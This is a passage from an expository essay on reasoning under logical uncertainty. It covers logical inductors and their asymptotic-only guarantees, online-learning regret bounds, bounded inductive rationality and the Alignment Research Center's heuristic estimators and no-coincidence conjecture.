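| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Give every consistent theory with listable axioms a positive probability | Met |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Predict observations as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor | Met in the limit |
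| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Have well-behaved conditional probabilities | Met |
| 10 | Introspection | Know what it believes | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | Expect its later beliefs to be more accurate | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Avoid Dutch books in practice | Met, as the criterion itself |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Approach certainty in a universal claim as its instances come in | Failed |
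| 14 | Efficiency | Run fast enough to be useful | Failed |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Spend its effort on the claims that matter for a decision | Failed |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Reason sensibly about impossible suppositions | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | Let a new theory gain support from facts already known | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues gave these verdicts. Counterpossible questions are about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. For example, a mathematician would say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve that is not modular. Standard logic is less helpful, because everything follows from a contradiction. The desideratum about old evidence concerns the problem that Garber discussed in the case of Mercury's orbit.

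### From many theorems to good reasoning

Garrabrant and colleagues take the ten additional results as evidence that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical claims. They compare this with the traditional case for Bayesian probability, where many attractive properties also follow from ruling out Dutch books.

The inference has some force because the definition includes none of the ten properties. It still implies the ones concerning frequencies, coherence and open-mindedness, although earlier methods for coherence and for frequencies had looked hard to reconcile. This is better evidence than a criterion that simply listed the desired properties would provide.

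But the desiderata provide less evidence than their number suggests. Several of the theorems are special cases of others. Calibration follows from the result about bias, and timely learning follows from a general theorem about linear relations between sentences. The desiderata are also informal, and each can be made precise in several ways. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic only in their limiting probabilities, and they can assign probability 0 to an unrefuted sentence on any particular day. The calibration theorem also allows a reasoner to look badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some of the demands.

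Much less plausible criteria, such as logical omniscience, would also imply many of the desiderata. A logically omniscient reasoner is coherent, recognises every provable pattern at once, is calibrated on every list of sentences that the axioms can settle, and never loses to a bookmaker on such sentences. But omniscience is not a reasonable goal for limited reasoners because no program can achieve it, whereas a program can meet the logical induction criterion. The existence of the algorithm therefore matters as much to the argument as the theorems do.

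The criterion isn't sufficient for good reasoning. If someone replaces all of a logical inductor's probabilities with zeros on day 23, or on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. The criterion doesn't seem necessary either. A careful mathematician with a fixed amount of time each day would eventually lose to some trader whose running time grows like n¹⁰⁰, but this doesn't make her unreasonable, because her beliefs might be as good as anyone could achieve with her resources. The criterion compares a reasoner with a particular class of competitors, and the appropriate class depends on the reasoner's computing power.

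A different objection applies to betting arguments in general. If someone could take a reasoner's money, something is wrong with its probabilities, but that doesn't explain what makes other probabilities right. On this view, the criterion justifies a theory only after the fact, because it approves a set of beliefs on the grounds that no trader beats them.

The idea behind Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs gives a partial answer. For each theorem, they describe a trader that would profit if the property failed, and the trader's strategy identifies the pattern that the prices didn't reflect. For prg, the prices are wrong because they don't reflect the fact that every earlier sentence on the list turned out to be true. The money lost is only a measure of the error. This seems a good answer for patterns, because it explains which evidence the reasoner ignored and why ignoring it was a mistake.

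The answer is much less convincing for individual changes of belief. The criterion does not determine, for example, how much Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes should raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Two logical inductors can change their beliefs by different amounts after the same proof without any trader profiting from either. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account of single updates. The criterion therefore doesn't explain why one fact supports another, although it does explain why certain habits of belief are bad in the long run.

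### Predicting another program

Levine (2026) proposes a use for graded beliefs of this kind in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians to work on the subject. The proposal concerns programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and if Peano arithmetic proves only truths about what the programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

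FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. A version with a limited search can therefore run out of time before finding the proof and defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available, and offers logical induction as one precise way to get it. The sentence φ would be "the opponent cooperates", and the agent would revise Pₙ(φ) while it kept searching for a proof.

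The criterion works well here if the agent meets a long series of opponents. Suppose a fast program can write out the opponents' code, and every one of them provably cooperates, but the proofs are too long to find in time. A logical inductor will learn to expect cooperation or, if some opponents defect in an apparently random way, how often they defect. An agent that uses only proofs can't learn either of these things.

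It is less clear what the agent gains against a single opponent. The criterion doesn't restrict any one probability, so a logical inductor could assign 99% probability to a hostile program cooperating, and the agent might have to act on that probability an hour later. An opponent that can read the agent's code may be able to predict its probabilities and wait to defect until the agent assigns a high probability to cooperation.

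## Reliability at a given time and for a given decision

An agent that has an hour to decide whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program needs a probability that is good now. The guarantees that follow from the logical induction criterion are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as time goes to infinity but give no date by which it happens. They imply little about any particular day, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. The earlier example ruined only day 23, but a logical inductor would still meet the criterion if someone replaced its beliefs for the first million days with nonsense.

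This is possible because the criterion forbids only unlimited gains. A trader who makes $1,000 a day from the nonsense ends up with a billion dollars, which is still a finite amount. The proof turns this into an argument about two traders.

1. Let P be the original market and P′ the version that starts with a million days of nonsense. Suppose some fast trader T exploits P′.
2. Build a second trader that trades on P. It copies T, but carries a stored record of the nonsense prices and uses them wherever T would look up a price from the first million days. The record has a fixed size, so the second trader is also fast.
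3. After day 1,000,000, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices.
4. Their net worths can therefore differ only by what they gained or lost during the first million days, and that difference has a fixed limit. If T has unlimited gains and limited losses, so does the second trader.
5. The second trader therefore exploits P, which is impossible if P is a logical inductor.

For any date, there is a logical inductor whose beliefs are still worthless on that date. Knowing only that a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion is therefore no reason to rely on its beliefs today, or in a thousand years. The same is true of any criterion that constrains only a reasoner's behavior in the limit, including coherence in the limit.

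### What the algorithm adds

A real reasoner runs a particular program, which might have better guarantees than the criterion provides. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program's runtime "abysmal" but say little else about its speed. The runtime depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices, and they don't specify that order. Brute force takes a lot of computation in any order. With only twenty sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10^40 possible price lists, and the program may have to check each one against about a million combinations of true and false.

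A "day" in the theory is also just a step in a sequence, with no fixed length. A trader that takes n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, even though that is a googol steps on day 10. Real computers give no particular reason to set the limit at polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because it makes the proofs convenient. For example, a program that runs one polynomial-time program after another is still polynomial-time.

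The construction does imply one bound that holds on every day. Since the pool of traders gains less than $1 and the others lose at most $2 between them, no single member can contribute as much as $3. Before the algorithm scales its orders by 2^(−k−b), the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has therefore gained less than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The trader from the proof of timely learning gains at least ten cents per purchase and needs a budget of $1. If this trader is hundredth on the list, the bound is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars, which allows about 10^32 bad prices. Weighting the orders by 2^(−b)/(k(k + 1)) instead also keeps the pool's total losses below $2, and it reduces the bound to $60,600, or 606,000 purchases.

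Even this improved bound is useless for predicting timing, because the trader has to wait for each proof. If the proof of the nth theorem takes until day 2ⁿ, a purchase on day 10 occupies the trader until day 1,024. A purchase on day 1,024 then occupies it until day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, and the bound allows hundreds of thousands of further purchases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to make their own proofs easy and that cleverer traders could profit sooner. A cleverer trader would give a better bound, but they do not derive one.

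No improvement can produce a computable timetable for all theorems. Such a timetable would be a program that takes any sentence φ and any margin ε and names a day after which a logical inductor's probability for φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after the named one on which the probability is not above 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting probability below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no such timetable is computable.

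This result is less damaging than it sounds. The argument assumes only that the reasoner is computable and non-dogmatic, so it applies equally to Demski's prior. Proof search has the same limitation, since no program can predict how long the proof of an arbitrary theorem will be. The result also does not rule out timetables for narrower classes of questions, such as claims about programs with known running times.

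*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies two gaps in the theory of logical inductors. The theory provides no estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task, and it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. The second gap matters for oversight because overseers cannot tell from a minimum standard of performance what the reasoner will be unable to work out.

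### Guarantees with dates

Guarantees with dates do exist in online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictors who face questions one at a time. Take N forecasters and give them equal weights that add up to 1. For each question, predict the weighted average of their probabilities. When the answer arrives, multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−s/2), where s is that forecaster's squared error on the question. The method's regret is the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best forecaster, and at every moment

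regret ≤ 2 ln N.

The proof bounds the total weight from above and below. If the method's total error so far is A, the total weight is at most e^(−A/2). If the best forecaster's total error is B, the total weight is at least e^(−B/2)/N, which is that forecaster's weight alone. Together, these bounds give A ≤ B + 2 ln N. For a thousand forecasters, 2 ln N is about 13.8, so after 10,000 questions the method's average error is at most 0.0014 higher than the best forecaster's.

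Such a bound would be very useful for logical uncertainty, but it depends on getting answers promptly. If the answer to each question arrives just before the hundredth question after it, one can rotate among a hundred copies of the method, so that each copy learns one answer before facing its next question. The regret can then reach 1,380, or 0.138 per question, which is more than half the error of someone who always answers 50%. If the answers take 2ⁿ days, the bound soon becomes worthless. It also requires a finite list of forecasters, and it doesn't make the predictions coherent with each other. Regret bounds thus provide a guarantee by a definite date, but relying on them means giving up most of what made logical inductors attractive, including their ability to learn from theorems long before the proofs arrive.

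Another way to make the theory more practical is to use weaker traders. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a limited subject, such as one area of mathematics, and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time. Standard approximation methods could then look for prices at which these traders have little to gain. Whether the resulting reasoner would learn logical patterns well is, they say, an open empirical question. As with any stricter limit on traders, it would be less capable. Using weaker traders would also not give a date by which prices become reliable, because the argument that prices could be nonsense for a million days applies to any class of traders that can store a table of old prices.

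One can also defend the theory as a model of ideal reasoning rather than a tool. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, yet practical methods that combine many predictors often work well, and Garrabrant and colleagues hope their idea will lead to similar practical methods. This hope is reasonable, but under this defense the theorems are not evidence about any system that someone might use. A designer would still have to show how close the system comes to the ideal after a given amount of computing. Levine describes a similar gap in the theory of FairBot. Two copies with limited searches cooperate once the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem. Levine remarks that an explicit bound would turn the argument from a proof that cooperation is possible into a statement of how much computing it requires.

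### Counting the cost of thinking

Savage asked in 1967 for a theory that counts the cost of thinking, which more accurate probabilities alone do not provide. Suppose someone can have either 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a certain binary digit of π is a 1. Without calculating, she values the ticket at 50 cents, so she takes the 60 cents. If she calculates the digit first, she collects $1 half the time and 60 cents the other half, for an average of 80 cents. The calculation is therefore worth 20 cents, and she should do it only if it costs less than that.

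The probability of 1/2 behind these figures holds only until someone calculates the digit. Good called such time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, such probabilities cannot obey the standard probability axioms, but under many later theories of bounded rationality, an agent should still assign ordinary probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

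Working out whether a calculation is worthwhile also takes time, and one could ask whether that is worthwhile too, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Good (1971) with an early distinction between perfect, "type I" rationality and "type II" rationality, which applies to deciding how to deliberate. Their own proposal avoids the regress by judging whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in a given class, such as those that fit on the same machine, would do better. The program doesn't have to justify each decision to think or stop thinking, as long as it performs well overall. But the designer has to find the best program, which is usually very hard.

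Garrabrant and colleagues point out that nobody can direct their logical induction algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It works through traders and theorems in a fixed order, even if an urgent decision depends on a single logical sentence. The researchers speculate that a separate program could direct the effort and use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant to the conjecture, but they have not developed the idea.

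### Learning which choices keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) focuses on choices. In each round, an agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory refers only to rewards the agent actually receives, not to what the other options would have given. This avoids a problem with simply combining a logical inductor's probabilities with the usual rule of maximizing expected reward. That approach requires the agent to know what would happen if it took actions that it will not take.

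The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than its own estimate, and tests it in some of the rounds where it takes the recommended option. The record of a hypothesis is the sum, over its tests, of the reward minus the promise. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

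- it does not overestimate, which means that the average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most 0 in the limit;
- it covers every hypothesis in the class, which means that if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis falls towards minus infinity over those rounds.

The first requirement is weak by itself, because an agent could meet it while choosing foolishly, as long as it expected little. The second prevents this by requiring the agent to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose promises come true.

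A version of the choice about π shows how these requirements work together. In round t, the agent can take a sure 0.6 or a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 from some round on, and to avoid overestimating, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, betting on them pays only 0.5 on average, so the share of rounds in which it does so must shrink to zero.

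If the sure payment is 0.4, the agent learns to bet on the digits. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test, so its record grows and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. A hypothesis that promises 0.7 falls short by about 0.2 per test, so its record is about −20 after 100 tests. The agent may keep rejecting this hypothesis, but only if it continues to test it occasionally.

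The main theorems generalize the example. If a fast program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. The same holds for options whose rewards look random to the agent, with their mean in place of the guaranteed amount. A third theorem shows that two such agents playing a game against each other can settle on nearly any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by sticking to one move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, although the theorem doesn't imply that they will settle on it.

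Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build the agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke, but a small allowance in every round ensures that they can eventually bid again. The agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. It must take longer, because otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

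The auction gives a guarantee that holds at any given time, but only for the first requirement. The agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance given out so far. In one example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the total after a million rounds is less than 24. But with allowances this small, a good hypothesis may have to wait a long time before it can win. If richer hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the hundredth hypothesis has to save for more than 10^2,000 rounds. Replacing n with √n cuts the wait to about six million rounds, but raises the possible overestimation by then to an average of about 0.0013 per round. A designer can therefore shorten the wait for good hypotheses by letting the bound on average overestimation shrink more slowly.

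The two requirements have the same weakness as the logical induction criterion. If later rounds don't depend on earlier choices, an agent that meets both requirements would still meet them if its first million choices were foolish. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They say there cannot be a theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, for example, or of the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agents are also myopic, and would take a slightly higher reward now even if doing so ruined every later round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified theory could also imply coherence.

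The theory does not include the cost of thinking, but one could partly meet Savage's demand by making "calculate first" one of the options and subtracting its cost from the reward. In the example with 60 cents, calculating would leave the agent with an average of 70 cents if it cost 10 cents, and 50 cents if it cost 30. After enough similar choices, the agent would learn to calculate in the first case and not in the second. This works only for kinds of thinking that the agent can try many times.

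Regret is a less suitable standard for choices than for predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which the value of each option depends on the probability that the agent picks the first one. An agent that always picks the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always picks the second earns only 0.25 but has zero regret, because the first would have paid no more. Decision theorists disagree about problems of this kind, but it seems odd to call the first agent irrational for its regret when it earns three times as much.

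### Rare questions with high stakes

An accuracy score averaged over many questions can hide the errors that matter. Suppose one reasoner answers a million yes-or-no questions with complete certainty and gets only 100 wrong, for a mean squared error of 0.0001. A second reasoner gives 90% probability to the right answer every time, for an error of 0.01, which is a hundred times worse. But if $1 million depends on each of the 100 questions the first reasoner got wrong, and almost nothing on the others, acting on its answers loses $100 million, while acting on the answers the second considers more likely loses nothing.

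Logical inductors offer some protection against errors on important claims. If these claims are all theorems and a fast program can list them, timely learning ensures that an inductor is badly wrong about only finitely many of them. For other claims, the theorem about average bias still holds when all the weight is on the important ones, provided a fast program can recognize them. Neither result helps if there are only 100 important questions, because the inductor may be wrong about all of them and still meet the criterion. The results also don't account for how much is at stake. If the inductor's error on the nth question is 1/n but the stakes are n² dollars, the expected loss keeps growing even as the probabilities improve.

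Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can fail the test forever. Suppose that only rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are important, and that each offers a safe option that pays 1 and a ruinous option that pays 0. The agent could behave well in all other rounds but, in every important one, estimate that it will get 1 and choose the ruinous option. It would still satisfy the second requirement, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1 and so the agent never rejects one in those rounds. It would also satisfy the first, because by round 1,000,000 its overestimates in the important rounds total only 6, which hardly changes the average, and the effect shrinks over time.

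Testing creates the opposite danger for an agent that estimates more cautiously. If a hypothesis keeps promising 1 for the ruinous option and the agent's estimate stays lower, the agent has to try that option infinitely often. It can't confine the tests to harmless rounds, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that tests are of no use in rounds where the hypothesis promises nothing. This is an acceptable way to learn when losses are small and recoverable, but a bad policy if a single test can do permanent damage.

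The obvious remedy is to weight errors by their stakes, and the regret bound can be adapted to do this. If S is the highest stake on any question, the bound becomes 2S ln N. With a thousand forecasters and a highest stake of $1 million, the method's total stake-weighted error can exceed the best forecaster's by nearly $14 million. This is a strong guarantee for someone who faces thousands of such questions and can afford the losses. It gives no assurance to someone who faces only one, such as whether to build a successor that nobody can later switch off, because it allows almost fourteen completely wrong answers at the highest stake.

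## Estimates from incomplete arguments, and resistance to selected ones

A long-run guarantee is little help to someone facing a single important question, but she may have arguments that bear on that question. Mathematicians often trust such arguments when nobody has a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how an argument short of a proof should change an estimate. They work with a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. The estimator only has to use the arguments well, not find them.

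Christiano and his coauthors at the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI alignment, start from the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise it if we later notice a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao described essentially the same heuristic in 2012. Christiano and his coauthors want to make it precise enough for a program to apply.

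### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and x + 2 is independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)², and adding this up over all x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

The two conditions are not independent, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 then reduces the estimate by a factor of 3/4. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it with probability only 1/3. Each larger prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is slightly below 1.

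| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| By 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | 8,248 |

A direct count finds 8,169 pairs, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. If the pairs were scattered at random with an average of 8,248, the count would typically differ from that average by about 91, so an error of 79 is unremarkable. The first estimate was off by 1,922, about 24 times the typical deviation for a random count with that estimate as its average.

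Christiano and colleagues distinguish estimates that miss by chance from estimates that miss because the estimator has overlooked a connection. The probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only the first risk. The same heuristic argument that gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

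The method is still useful far beyond the primes. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that some 256-bit input produces 256 zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and no feasible search could provide a better answer. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged for themselves what was convincing.

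For some claims, a heuristic argument may be the best anyone can ever have. Let f be a complicated function that outputs 0s and 1s with no apparent pattern, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s. This is almost certainly true if f has no hidden structure, but a proof would probably have to exploit structure that f may not have.

A logical inductor would not automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the reasoning above, although it could learn to rely on such reasoning after it has led to good predictions. By contrast, a heuristic estimator should respond to the content of such an argument the first time it is given one.

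### What a good estimator should do

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. To estimate the probability of a sentence, let Y be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Christiano and colleagues want G to return the right value for a constant, and also to have these properties:

- linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π), for any constants a and b;
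- respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.

Repeating or reordering arguments should make no difference. They add two demands that they can state only informally: irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and G should presume independence when no argument suggests a connection.

Simple estimators fail even on small examples. Suppose G estimates a quantity by taking the midpoint of its best proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. G then estimates 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

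A more sophisticated estimator keeps track of averages and correlations, and treats any correlation it has not calculated as zero. This one is linear but does not respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If the estimator has not calculated the covariance of X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

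although a square can't be negative. In this case there is a sensible repair, which is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance. The estimate then becomes 0.42. For relationships among more variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation. Replacing every impossible estimate with 0 would respect the proof, but it would throw away what the other calculations had revealed and could break linearity.

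Neyman later found an algorithm that is linear and respects proofs when estimating how often a logical circuit outputs 1. However, an argument that contains no useful information can still change the algorithm's estimates, so linearity and respect for proofs are not enough to make an estimator trustworthy.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

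Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. Calculating the first digit will probably change the estimate, but beforehand there is no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

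Iterated estimation expresses this idea formally. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, an estimator that has considered only Π′ should expect that considering the rest of Π would not, on average, change its estimate. Bayesian reasoners have a similar property, and the next section covers what a reasoner should expect of its own future beliefs.

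Iterated estimation does not catch every predictable error. Suppose an estimator overreacts to learning that the digit for √101 is d, changing its estimate from 90 to 90 + 2(d − 4.5). The revised estimates still average 90, as iterated estimation requires, because the overreactions cancel out. But if the digit is 9, the estimator gives 99 when it should give 94.5. Anyone who knows the digit can therefore predict whether the estimate is too high or too low.

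Error orthogonality rules this out. It requires that, for any quantities X and Y, and for any Π₁ and Π₂ that are both contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity, X, based on arguments already taken into account. If the expected product were positive, the error would tend to be higher when the estimate of X was higher, and the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of its estimate of X. For the overreacting estimator, let X be the digit for √101. The expected product is then −8.25 instead of 0, because a high digit goes with an estimate of Y that is too high.

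Both conditions refer to G's estimates of its own outputs, which makes them hard to use. A designer could satisfy iterated estimation without improving any other estimate, by having the program recognize expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′). The conditions also give little guidance to someone searching for an estimator, since even their simplest consequences involve code she has not yet written. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether combining the conditions with linearity and respect for proofs would rule out such tricks.

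They also tried requiring errors to average out over a specified collection of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the collection is 0. This requirement avoids self-reference, but it caused trouble in both cases they studied. For the expected product of several correlated normal variables, they proved that using a weighted sum to combine two natural estimates into one that is accurate with respect to both is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle.

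The other case was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from each row and each column gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. It can be estimated quickly from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. Linear regression combines these estimates accurately on average, but the result can be negative even when no entry is, which is impossible for the permanent itself. This happens for a 3 × 3 grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent is 0. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the grand total. It stays nonnegative when no entry is negative, but it fails the accuracy test.

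Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute, partly because the choice of collection seems arbitrary. They still believe in the principle but have no formal version that satisfies them. This is a weakness, because the principle is easy to accept informally, but each attempt to formalize it either permits cheating or rejects sensible estimates.

### Must every coincidence have a reason?

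A heuristic estimator can only be as good as the arguments available to it. If some striking mathematical facts are true for no reason, no argument will correct the estimates that miss them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

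The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns a restricted version of this idea into a conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit inputs to 3n-bit outputs so that each output determines its input. A circuit C has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle of the strings, this would be extremely unlikely. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about a thousand, and the probability of none is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have the property, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

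The conjecture states that some polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, meets two conditions:

- for every C with the property, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

The advice serves as an explanation. It need not be a proof, because V may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property. If V could never do so, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every true claim of this general type has a short proof that a program can check quickly.

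Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it. According to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and its research program partly depends on it, but the center had not worked on it directly for some time. A later paper by other researchers, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given a further plausible assumption.

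In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing the conjecture's circuits with neural networks. They prove that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies to its input averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, and ReLU, another common function, meets it after a constant is subtracted. In networks that meet the condition, a striking pattern in the outputs would be as surprising as it is in a random circuit.

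A skeptic can reply that some facts may have no explanation shorter than an exhaustive check, and the evidence so far doesn't rule this out. Mathematicians' experience favors Gowers's view, but mathematicians mostly study objects with enough structure to support theorems, so they would rarely come across an inexplicable fact even if such facts were common.

### Competing with sampling

Running a program on random inputs is usually enough to estimate its average behavior. An estimator that reasons from arguments is of practical interest if it can do at least as well for the same effort. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and for the same effort. A mechanistic algorithm exploits the structure of the problem and never assumes that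 unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the program, illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 20. A sampler divides that sum by 1,000 and estimates 0.02. The mechanistic estimator presumes that each score is as likely to be +1 as −1 and is unrelated to the others. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known scores are no evidence about the rest, which are expected to add up to 0. The estimator therefore divides 20 by 2^30 and estimates about 0.00000002.

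If the presumption is right, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate will be off by about that much, compared with about 0.03 for the sampler. If instead 60% of the numbers had a score of +1, the true average would be 0.2. The sampler would come close to that, but the mechanistic estimator would stay near 0 until someone gave it an argument that explained the excess. Its advantage therefore depends on every such excess having an explanation that someone can find.

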